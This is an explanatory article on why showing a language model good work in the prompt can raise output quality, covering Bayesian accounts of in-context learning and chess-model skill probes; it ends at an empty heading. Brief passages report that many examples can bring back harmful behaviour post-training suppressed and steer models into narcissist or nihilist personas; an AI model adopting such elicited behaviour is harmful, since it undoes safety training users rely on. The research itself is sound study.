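# Prompting language models with examples of good work: why it raises quality, and what it leaves unchanged

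## What does it mean to steer a model by showing it good work?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next. It can write for pages by picking a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. The text a person supplies at the start is called the prompt. Some people include a piece of skilled work in the prompt, such as a clean computer function or a polished paragraph, before asking for another of the same sort, hoping the new piece will be as good. This takes almost no effort and doesn't change the model itself, which makes the practice attractive but also limits what it can achieve.

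### Predicting the next piece of text

The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates prediction with the opening "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the program picks "all", it adds that word to the text and the model computes new probabilities, in which "the" is now at 0.77. Real models repeat the same loop with tokens, which are words or parts of words.

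The model computes p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. Small changes to the earlier tokens can change this probability a lot. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model might rate "home" as likely and "bananas" as unlikely after "Can you come". Changing "come" to "eat" reverses that ranking.

The probability of a whole continuation is the product of these single steps. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens that follow, then

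p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The prompt x appears in every factor, so it continues to influence the output after the first sentence. Each factor also includes the text the model has already written, so a clumsy opening becomes part of what the model continues.

To turn the probabilities into output, the program can either always take the most likely token or sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* compares the options using the opening "The city of Paris is". Always taking the most likely token yields "the capital of France". Unrestricted sampling can produce "accordion Tuesday gravel", because thousands of very unlikely tokens together hold some probability. A common compromise, nucleus sampling, draws only from the most likely tokens, up to a set share of the total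 probability, and in this example it yields a remark about the city's architecture. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more even or more lopsided before the draw. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can produce good work on one run and poor work on the next, so a single impressive output is weak evidence that a prompt helps.

### Base, post-trained and reasoning models

Developers train models in stages, and the effect of a good example depends on which stage the model has reached. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its predictions) until it predicts a huge body of text well. The result is a base model, which continues text but may not do what the text asks. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a case in which an early model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied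 with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation, since lists of such requests exist.

Post-training changes the weights again. Developers train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses in which human or machine judges have chosen the one they prefer. They train reasoning models further on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and these models learn to write out long reasoning before answering.

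Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that a base model is trained to produce plausible text, and that correct answers are a by-product. Better training data does not remove the problem, because good textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose. A base model given a question followed by "Answer:" may continue with a common mistake and explain why it is wrong. In post-training, by contrast, a special marker precedes each response, and every response is supposed to be successful, so the marker comes to signal that good work follows.

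If that is right, exemplars (complete pieces of work placed in the prompt as samples) should make more difference in a base model than in a post-trained one. A bare question leaves open whether an expert, a student or a joker is about to answer. An exemplar can help settle this, but post-training has already settled much of it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives some support for this, noting that models trained on instructions seem to need fewer examples. It also says that reasoning models have absorbed into their weights the step-by-step style that users once had to request.

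The boundary between base and post-trained models is less clear than the labels suggest. In *LiveFact* (2026), a test of fake-news detection, the base version of Qwen3, an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged 61.10%, close to the post-trained version's 63.62%. The base version of Llama 3.1, a model of the same size, averaged 5.14%, mostly because it did not put its verdict in the required brackets. Someone looking only at the scores could easily have mistaken this formatting failure for a lack of ability.

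### One request, three prompts

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) tried several ways of asking GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, to translate a French sentence into English. The prompts below are slightly simplified versions of theirs.

| Form | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Bare | "Translate French to English:", then the sentence |
| With a quality phrase | The sentence, then "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:" |
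| With an exemplar | Another French sentence and a skilled English version of it, then the new sentence and the word "English:" |

The bare prompt names the task and little else, so a base model could continue it with a translation or with more French. A quality phrase, meaning one that describes work as skilled without showing any of it, adds that whatever comes next is by a master. It doesn't specify whether a masterly translation here would be literal or free, formal or chatty. The exemplar contains an actual translation, from which a model can pick up the layout, the register, how freely to translate, and perhaps the translator's level of competence.

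A quality phrase can also be untrue, and even a small chance of that can greatly reduce its value. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) calculates the loss in a simple mathematical setting, where the task is to predict numbers from a hidden linear rule with d coefficients. A description of the task supplies a guess at the rule. Its specificity, c, measures how close the guess is when the description concerns the right task, and its reliability, p, is the chance that it does. The description's value is the number of worked examples that would reduce an ideal predictor's error by the same amount. When little else is known about the rule, a fully reliable description is worth about c + d + 1 examples, or 106 when d = 5 and c = 100. If the same description has a one-in-ten chance of being about some other task, its value drops to 4.7 examples. Making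 it more specific barely helps, because the ceiling is roughly p²d. Once the predictor has also seen 100 examples, the doubtful description is worth a further 83.5, because the examples provide evidence of whether it applies.

Prose and code are very different from linear rules, so the numbers do not carry over, but the two properties seem to. Nguyen and colleagues' example of a vague description is "write this report as an accountant", which leaves most of the task open. "Written by an expert" is no more specific, and people can easily write it above bad work.

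Prompting with no examples is called zero-shot prompting, and prompting with a handful is called few-shot. The terms became common with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically put 10 to 100 solved examples in the model's prompt and measured large gains on many tasks without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the gains don't carry over to a new conversation.

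### The underlying distribution

To say that an exemplar improved the output, we need a baseline. The natural one is the underlying distribution, meaning the probabilities that the model's fixed weights give to possible continuations of the bare request, with no exemplar or quality phrase. Write θ for the weights, x for the request, e for an exemplar and y for a continuation. The underlying distribution is p_θ(y | x), and adding the exemplar gives p_θ(y | e, x), with the same θ. Changing the text to the right of the bar in this way is called conditioning, whereas fine-tuning changes θ.

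The probabilities a model assigns without an exemplar come from the same weights as those it assigns with one, and neither set is truer or deeper, so the word "underlying" can mislead. Reynolds and McDonell describe a base model's response to a prompt as a distribution over the ways *any* person could continue it, rather than the ways one particular person would. Argyle and colleagues similarly treat GPT-3 as holding many distributions, with the context selecting among them. On either description, a request without an exemplar gets a mix of skilled and unskilled continuations, and the case for exemplars is that they may shift the mix toward the skilled ones.

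The baseline also differs between models. Post-training changes θ, so a post-trained model has a different underlying distribution from its base model, usually one that already favours helpful and tidy answers. If an exemplar improves such a model's output only slightly, the model may be ignoring exemplars, or the bare request may already produce most of the quality an exemplar could bring. Commercial chat products also silently place the company's own instructions, sometimes thousands of tokens of them, before the user's text, so the model receives more than the bare request.

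### What an exemplar supplies

An example specifies the task and its format. Brown and colleagues mention a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash. Even a person might not know which columns to include, but one sample table would show them. For some tasks, examples seem to do little more than this. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the correct labels in classification and multiple-choice examples with random ones, and performance barely fell. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input to expect and the overall layout.

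An exemplar also gives the model content to copy. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the induction head, a small circuit inside the model that may account for part of this copying. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "vintage cars" appeared earlier and "vintage" has just appeared again, "cars" becomes more likely. When researchers disabled such circuits, models became much worse at learning from examples in the prompt.

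Copying from an example can make a model's output worse. Reynolds and McDonell found that with a plain "French: … English: …" layout, adding one example lowered the translation score of a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 33.3 to 27.6. Judging by the outputs, the model seemed to have continued the example as if it were the start of a story. With ten examples, the score was back to 33.4.

Finally, an example may signal a level of quality. A careful proof or a well-written paragraph is evidence of its author's skill, and whatever the same author writes next will probably be about as good. This is the effect people mean when they talk about showing a model good work. It is also the hardest to observe on its own, because every example also has a format and content.

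### A fair test of the quality effect

If adding an excellent example to a bare prompt raises the score, the whole gain could come from showing the model the right format. Llama scored 5.14% on *LiveFact*, and one mediocre example with its verdict in the right brackets would probably have raised that sharply. A test of quality has to compare examples that match in task and format and differ only in how good they are.

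OpenAI researchers ran a comparison of this kind in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced the code-writing model Codex. They started with 158 short programming problems, each with a description, a reference solution and automatic tests. For 30 of these, they wrote a second solution containing a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step early. Before each test problem, they placed three descriptions with either correct or buggy Python solutions, in the same layout and drawn from the same 30 problems, excluding the one being tested. They also ran the problems with no examples, which makes it possible to tell whether a gap between the two sets came from good examples raising the quality of the code or bad ones lowering it.

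One objection is that quality may drop because buggy code is unusual input that the model handles poorly, rather than because the model matches the level of the examples. The researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, since Codex trained on public code full of ordinary mistakes and they had chosen bugs of that kind. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on how typical the bugs were.

Sets of exemplars are hard to match, even when every exemplar is correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 examples of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They then negated some of the sentences, changing "I can say … that this film is wonderful" to "I can't say …", for instance, and updated the labels to fit. The labels were still correct, and the task, layout and order were unchanged, but accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, in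 some cases below the models' accuracy with no examples. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to a prompt full of negations making reversal look like part of the rule. Anyone comparing good exemplars with bad ones therefore needs to check whether the two sets also differ in subject, length, difficulty or phrasing, since any of these could produce a gap by itself.

### What counts as good

For code and mathematics, researchers usually take quality to mean correctness, meaning that the program passes its tests or the answer matches the key. In chess, it means strong moves and won games. Researchers have often measured translation quality indirectly, by how much the machine's wording overlaps with a human translator's, as Reynolds and McDonell did for GPT-3. Jurafsky and Martin note that a good translation could share no words with the reference and score zero.

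Prose has no answer key, so researchers ask readers to judge it, and the result depends on which readers they ask. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and trained writers imitate celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. The models, which newer ones have since overtaken, worked from instructions and a few examples. Readers with graduate degrees in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages for writing quality (the odds ratio for choosing the AI passage was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference). College-educated general readers favoured the AI passages produced by the same prompting method, with an odds ratio of 1.82. The trained readers agreed with one another moderately well (0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the general readers hardly agreed at all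 (0.08).

There are further reasons why a result about one kind of quality may not apply to another. A model can pick up the polish of an example paragraph from the text and continue it. But the correctness of a proof depends on steps that the model has to work out for each new problem, so a correct proof of something else may contribute little beyond its layout. The effect of copying also depends on the kind of work. A program may be better for borrowing the example's structure, but a story that borrows the example's best image has a fault that most readers would notice.

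## Why would a good example make the continuation better?

Language models train on text by writers of very different ability, including code by senior engineers and first-week students, edited essays, and careless comments. Few of these documents state how able their author is, but a file that opens with careful code usually continues with careful code. A model can therefore predict the second half of a document better if it estimates the author's ability from the first half, and training rewards better prediction. If models learn to make this estimate, a good example in the prompt should improve the text that follows.

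*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a small example of a model learning about authors whom its training text never describes. Andreas generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles, each by a single author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. No article names its author's type. Andreas then trained a small network to predict the articles. Partway through a new article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he fixed the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it wrote A-type text 89% of the time. The network had learned to represent the author's type, and the representation affected what it wrote. However, the authors in this experiment differed in belief rather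 than skill, and real authors don't fall into three distinct types.

### Averaging over possible authors

Let q be the author's skill, or latent quality ("latent" because the text does not state it and the model has to infer it). Let c be the prompt and y a continuation. Then

p(y | c) = Σ_q p(y | q, c) p(q | c)

Here p(q | c) is the probability that the author has skill q, given everything in the prompt, and p(y | q, c) is the probability that an author of that skill would continue with y. Multiplying the two and summing over all skill levels gives p(y | c), the probability of the continuation. A bare request gives little information about q, so the sum blends the work of all skill levels, roughly in proportion to how common they are in similar text. Adding a good example to the prompt changes those proportions.

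Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the change:

p(q | c) ∝ p(c | q) p(q)

The prior, p(q), is the probability of each skill level before the model has read the prompt. The likelihood, p(c | q), is the probability that an author of that level would write the prompt. Their product, scaled to sum to one, is the posterior. An example is evidence of expertise only to the extent that experts are more likely than other people to have written it. A correct one-line function that any beginner could write barely changes the posterior.

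The mixture formula follows from probability theory and would hold for any q, even a trait of the author unrelated to skill. The explanation also requires a trained model's predictions to depend on the skill visible in its prompt in roughly this way, and that could turn out to be false.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts write 5% of the relevant text and ordinary authors write the rest. An expert is four times as likely as an ordinary author to write each exemplar. The model solves the next problem 80% of the time when it continues as an expert and 30% of the time when it continues as an ordinary author.

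The odds of an expert start at 1 to 19, and each example multiplies them by four. After two examples they are 16 to 19, a probability of 16/35, or 46%. The expected success rate is 0.46 × 80% + 0.54 × 30%, or 53%.

| Exemplars | Probability of an expert | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 32.5% |
| 1 | 17% | 39% |
| 2 | 46% | 53% |
| 3 | 77% | 69% |
| 4 | 93% | 77% |

The second and third exemplars help most, because evidence moves a probability furthest when the question is open. Success never passes 80%, however many exemplars the prompt contains. Exemplars alter the weights in the sum, and even complete certainty that an expert is writing only gets the model to the rate it achieves when writing as one. That 80% belongs to the model, not to real experts, who might solve every problem. (There are exceptions to the ceiling, such as an exemplar containing a method the model lacked.)

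The example also assumes that each exemplar is independent evidence. Pasting in the same exemplar four times would not raise the probability to 93%, and four pieces by one author on one subject probably count for less than four unrelated pieces.

Suppose the exemplars are replaced with the words "written by an expert", which an ordinary author can easily type. If the phrase is 1.5 times as common above expert work as above ordinary work, the probability of an expert rises from 5% to 7% and expected success from 32.5% to 34%. If the phrase appears mostly in advertising and is only half as common above expert work, expected success falls slightly, to 31%. Repeating the phrase hardly helps, since anyone willing to write it once would write it twice. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a much simpler setting, where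 sequences of coin flips in the prompt outweighed explicit statements about the coin's bias.

The same arithmetic suggests why post-trained models might respond differently. Suppose post-training has raised the prior probability of an expert to 90%, so that a request with no exemplars succeeds 75% of the time. One good exemplar raises that success rate by less than four points, while one flawed exemplar, which an ordinary author is four times as likely as an expert to produce, lowers it by about ten. In the base model, with its 5% prior, the flawed exemplar lowers the success rate by only two points because the probability of an expert is already low. Post-trained models should therefore gain less from good exemplars than base models do, and lose more from flawed ones.

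Some evidence suggests that post-training acts mainly on the prior. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 by fitting a Bayesian formula to their responses to growing numbers of examples. Post-training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not reduced how readily examples could bring it back. It is unclear whether post-training affects clumsy work in the same way.

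### The formal version

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known mathematical treatment of this idea. It offers an explanation for why a model trained on ordinary documents can learn from a list of examples, even though few documents look like such a list. The explanation starts from the fact that documents are coherent. A biography, for example, typically goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model has to infer that the text is a biography to predict it well. The same inference leads from the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" to "Polish", even though no normal biography jumps from person to person.

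In Xie and colleagues' mathematical model, each document has a hidden concept, θ, which determines its statistical patterns. Given the concept, a hidden Markov model generates the text by moving at random between unseen states and emitting a token from each. They assume that the language model has learned the distribution of training documents perfectly, and that the concept behind the prompt's examples, θ*, occurs in training. Their other assumptions limit how much prompts can differ from documents. A separator stands between examples and does not strongly favour any concept, each example begins roughly as text after a separator would, and nothing in the prompt is impossible under θ*.

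After n examples, the likelihood of a wrong concept θ relative to the right one is exp(n · r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative number, the wrong concept's share shrinks exponentially. (In the invented example r is −ln 4, since each exemplar divides the ordinary author's relative weight by four.) The theorem requires that, for every wrong concept,

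Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up, over the tokens of one example, how far the two concepts' predictions differ, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The right side bounds the noise from the unnatural joins between examples. If the inequality holds, the model's top prediction becomes the best one possible for the task as the number of examples grows. Where two concepts are too alike to satisfy it, a proof under further conditions shows that longer examples still bring the error closer to the minimum.

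To test the theory, Xie and colleagues created GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents generated from five concepts, and trained small networks on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. It stayed flat when the training data came from a single concept, which left nothing to infer. Learning from examples also failed when the training documents consisted of random transitions or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. Some results went beyond the theory. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, and in one setting accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, perhaps because the prompt's unusual structure interfered with the networks' predictions.

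The theorem doesn't address skill, so to apply it to exemplars we have to treat "expert code" and "ordinary code" as two concepts and assume that they differ enough, token by token, to outweigh the noise. A good paragraph and a mediocre one share most of their words, so the evidence of quality may be weak and the model may need a long exemplar to accumulate enough of it. The failure on unseen concepts matches the ceiling in the worked example, because in both cases inference can only select from what training has supplied.

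### Do skilled authors have enough in common?

A model can carry skill over from one subject to another only if skilled authors in different subjects resemble one another. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) studies this condition for truthfulness, which is closely related to quality. It proposes that models group truthful sources by shared features, such as formality, into a "truthful persona".

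They tested the condition by training networks on equations from an invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, and for each operator, each of four simulated authors mostly used one of the two. In one version of the data, two authors were truthful about every operator and two about none. In the other, each author was truthful about a separate set of operators, so nobody was reliable in general. Only a network trained on the first version could generalise an author's truthfulness to operators it had not seen that author use.

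In Alpaca, a real model, a linear probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity) could predict from the question alone whether the coming answer would be true. It scored about 65% on a combined measure of precision and recall, which is modestly above chance. Putting twenty true question-and-answer pairs in the prompt substantially raised truthfulness on unrelated questions, but ten pairs did not. This is evidence that examples can convey a general trait as well as facts. It also suggests that an elegant sorting function in the prompt might do little to improve a legal brief unless good programmers and good lawyers write alike in ways a model can detect.

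### How belief shifts as exemplars accumulate

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of shift in real models in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama 3.1 up to 128 examples answered in the manner of a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, then asked whether it would make various statements. They combined this with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activity as it runs. They calculated the vector by subtracting the model's average activity on one set of texts from its average on a contrasting set.

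Their formula for the log odds that the model has adopted the persona is

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting log odds, N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. Examples add evidence, while steering works like a change in the prior. The exponent 1−α makes each further example count for a little less. Converting log odds to a probability produces an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. With some steering strengths held out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98. It also predicted the number of examples at which the persona would take over.

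In the invented case, discounting later examples with α = 0.5 would make four examples count as only two, lowering expected success from 77% to 53%.

An S-shaped curve is weak evidence for Bayesian inference, because many processes produce one. When Arora and colleagues fitted their Bayesian law and three competitors to complete learning curves from GINC, all four did about equally well, but the Bayesian law was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%. Bigelow and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence, because the way steering and examples combine is harder to predict. But their formula describes averages over many prompts and covers only two-way choices, and they tested it on models with under 10 billion parameters. A persona is also an easier target than skill, since each answer either matches it or doesn't.

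### How closely do models follow Bayes' rule?

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) argues that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips. If it generates more flips itself and reads them back, it has learned nothing new, so on average its prediction should not change. Any Bayesian learner has this property, called the martingale property, when the order of the data carries no information. Over 25 generated flips, most of the models tested passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100, failures were more frequent. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the property. A model writing a long piece after an exemplar also reads its own output, so its estimate of the author's skill may drift for the same reason.

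In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models are not exactly Bayesian, since reordering examples changes their predictions, and measure how much worse this makes the predictions. They gave two Qwen2.5 models 256 random binary digits and compared the models' slightly smoothed predictions for the next digit with those of an ideal Bayesian. The models did worse by only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction. This test is more relevant here than whether models are exactly Bayesian, because the case for exemplars depends on models updating in roughly the right direction by roughly the right amount. The result is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that most deviations come from poor priors rather than faulty updating.

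*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result for the skill explanation, from tests of seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. On coin flips, small models changed their predictions too little, and large ones often became too certain. In another task, the models read a viewer's film ratings, inferred which of four types the viewer belonged to, and predicted a further rating. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predicted ratings did not reliably improve to match. The mixture formula combines these two steps automatically, but a real model might recognise an exemplar as expert work and still not write like an expert.

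Newer models can do the Bayesian calculation explicitly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to state their probabilities as evidence arrived. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but came close to the correct posteriors when they could reason and run code, even in problems with no exact solution. Because the models were asked for these probabilities, the results don't settle whether an example implicitly shifts a model's later prose in a Bayesian way.

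### Other explanations

Examples might only identify the task, which the model then does as well as it otherwise would. This fits well with the finding that giving the examples random labels has only a small effect in classification tests. It is also compatible with everything Xie and colleagues proved, since their hidden concept could include the task but not the skill.

Another possibility is that models copy good material from the examples, partly through the induction heads mentioned earlier. Induction heads are a kind of attention head, a component that moves information from one place in the text to another. The evidence that disabling them damages learning from examples needs qualifying. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled different sets of heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. When they spared the induction heads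 that also did another job, removing the rest from models of over a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing heads at random.

That other job is to carry a function vector, a compact internal representation of the task. Todd, Li and colleagues discovered these vectors (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023) by running a model on prompts with examples, such as words and their opposites, and recording each attention head's average output. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled answers and put the recorded outputs back one head at a time to see which restored the right answer. To get the vector, they summed the outputs of the most effective heads (only ten in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model). When they added it to the model's activity on a single word with no examples, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. The vector for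 opposites also worked in the middle of ordinary sentences.

Function vectors could be how a model infers skill, rather than an alternative to inferring it. But Todd and colleagues studied simple tasks such as opposites, plurals and capital cities, where answers can be right or wrong but not more or less skilled. *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2022) shows that neurons in GPT-2 that respond to a concept in the input, such as birds, also push the output toward that concept when researchers force them on. Forcing on too many made the model repeat the word "bird". If some neurons respond to skilled writing, an exemplar might activate them and push the continuation toward skilled writing.

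The explanations make different predictions for a test in which exemplars match in task and layout and differ only in quality.

| Explanation | Effect of better exemplars | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The model infers skill | Better work, up to a ceiling | Flawed exemplars lead to new kinds of mistake, as well as repeats |
| Exemplars identify the task | None, once the task is clear | A few mediocre exemplars bring nearly the whole gain |
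| The model copies | Better only where the new piece can reuse something | The same flaws reappear, and the effect fades on less similar problems |
| The model carries a task vector | Better only if skilled and ordinary work have different vectors | Adding the "skilled" vector to a bare prompt reproduces the gain |

A drop in quality after buggy code could therefore come from either inference or copying. To tell which, someone would have to check whether the new programs repeat the bugs in the examples or contain different ones. Inference also requires the model to estimate the author's skill, and researchers have looked for such an estimate inside models trained on chess games.

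## Does a model track the skill of the text it reads?

Chess is a convenient place to look for such an estimate because players have numerical ratings and a computer can check the quality of every move. Games are also recorded as text that lists the moves in order, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and a language model can train on millions of these records just as it would on web pages. The list of moves doesn't include the players' skill levels, but strong and weak players choose differently in the same position, so skill is a latent quality here too.

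### How chess measures skill

The usual measure is the Elo rating, which normally runs from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for top professionals, according to Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. In the formula that *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) uses, a player rated R who meets an opponent rated R_opp has an expected score of

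E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opp − R)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 50%, a 200-point advantage brings 76%, and a 400-point advantage brings 91%. Players who score above E gain rating points and players who score below it lose them, so a rating depends on results and not on anyone's opinion of a player's style.

Language models can now play chess very well. QUEEN, the model in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), has a rating of 2697. Most of the models discussed here are much weaker, but a model that plays weakly can still detect whether other players are strong.

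### A skill estimate inside a small model

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration that a model can track the skill of the text it reads. Karvonen trained two small GPT models, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The models received only the moves, not the rules, and learned to predict the next character one at a time. The larger model, which has 16 layers, still made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

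Karvonen then trained a linear probe on the model's internal activity between turns 25 and 35 to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on a network of the same shape with random weights reached 69.3%, well above 50%, because such a network still preserves some information about the moves, including simple cues the probe can use. Training accounts for the other 21 points or so of accuracy.

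The test left out players rated between 1550 and 2050, which made it easier. When Karvonen used a probe to predict the exact rating, it was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for the untrained network. Most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a crude guess would be fairly close. The model clearly distinguishes weak players from strong ones, but there is weaker evidence that it can tell good players from slightly better ones. It had also seen at least 25 turns of play when it was probed, and a short exemplar might supply much less evidence.

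### Adding and subtracting skill

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Karvonen used activation steering to test whether the skill estimate affects play. Karvonen derived a "skill vector" from the difference between the model's activations on 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations while the model played. The model played Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at its weakest setting (about 1300 Elo), starting either from the normal position or after 20 random moves. The table gives the win rate over 5,000 games, with a draw counted as half a win.

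| Model and start | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, random moves first | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, random moves first | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Subtracting the vector made the models play much worse. Over 98% of their moves were still legal, but the decline is weak evidence by itself, because many ways of disturbing a network would make it play worse. An improvement is much harder to produce by accident. In games that began with random moves, adding the vector raised the larger model's win rate by 26.5 percentage points without changing its weights, so the model had been playing below its ability.

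From the normal start, the same model gained under 3 points. Karvonen suggests that it had little room to improve, since the average rating in the training games was 1690, which is higher than the model's own level. Converted with the Elo formula, the win rates show that the vector was worth about 230 rating points after random moves and about 23 from the normal start. Karvonen reported the best of several settings for the vector, which might explain part of the smaller gain but hardly the larger one. The mixture formula predicts this pattern, because raising the probability of a skilled author helps most when that probability was low. By analogy, a good exemplar should help most when the rest of the prompt suggests poor work.

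### Weak players or unfamiliar positions?

Karvonen attributes the collapse after random moves to the model treating them as the moves of weak players and continuing accordingly. In support, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 random-start games as low-skill. But random positions are also unlike anything in the training data, so the model may just handle them badly. The probe can't distinguish between these explanations because it could only label games low-skill or high-skill, and senseless moves look more like weak play than strong play.

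Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, found the same ambiguity with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model designed to write ordinary text. Carlini took positions from chess puzzles and used a program to find a second, absurd sequence of legal moves leading to the same board. In one, a player gives away the queen to a pawn. The model did only half as well on the same puzzles after the absurd sequences. Carlini suggested that the model might have inferred that the players were weak, or that it might have lost track of the pieces.

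Two findings suggest that skill is at least part of the answer. Zhang and colleagues' chess model, Allie, ranked a legal move first in 99.9% of positions from entirely random games, so a model of this kind can keep track of the board through random play. The comparison is indirect because Allie is larger than Karvonen's models and was trained on more games. The skill vector is better evidence. It comes from ordinary games and contains no information about where the pieces stand in a random one, so it is unlikely to correct errors in the model's record of the board. Yet it restored half of the win rate that Karvonen's larger model had lost because of the random moves. Unfamiliarity may well explain much of the remaining loss.

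Lopsided positions are a less likely cause. Twenty random moves often leave one side badly placed, but that should happen to each side about equally often, so the win rate would move toward 50% rather than fall to 17%.

Carlini's model also gave more weight to the moves than to a label that contradicted them. The prompt named the players as Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800. White then played the Bongcloud, a joke opening that brings the king out on the second move, and the model replied with the same opening. This was a terrible move but a good prediction, because people who play the Bongcloud usually aren't playing seriously.

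### Giving the model a rating

Carlini had the impression, without testing it formally, that the ratings in the prompt made little difference. *ChessGPT* (2023) similarly reports that changing the stated rating barely changed the quality of moves from a language model trained on chess material. A model may have encountered many ratings in training without learning to adjust its play to them.

Other developers build the rating into the model. Allie receives a token for each player before the game starts. The token is a blend of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000, so a 1500-rated player gets 60% of the 500 vector and 40% of the 3000 vector. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which uses a similar blend and predicts the move a human actually played 57.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for its predecessor, Maia-2. Supplying the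 seven previous positions substantially improved Maia-3's predictions, even though it already had the current board and both ratings. Earlier moves apparently carry information about a player that the rating doesn't, much as a sample of someone's work can be more informative than a grade.

A high rating brought out strong play in Allie, but grandmaster play required extra computation. Zhang and colleagues set the model to match each opponent's rating and had it play people online. It performed at 1134 against players rated around 1100, but only at 2136 against players rated around 2500. Setting it to 2500 and always taking its most likely move raised this to 2260. (Taking likelier moves can lift some chess models above the level of their training games.) It reached 2528 only when they let it search through possible future moves.

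### Knowing less, or using knowledge differently

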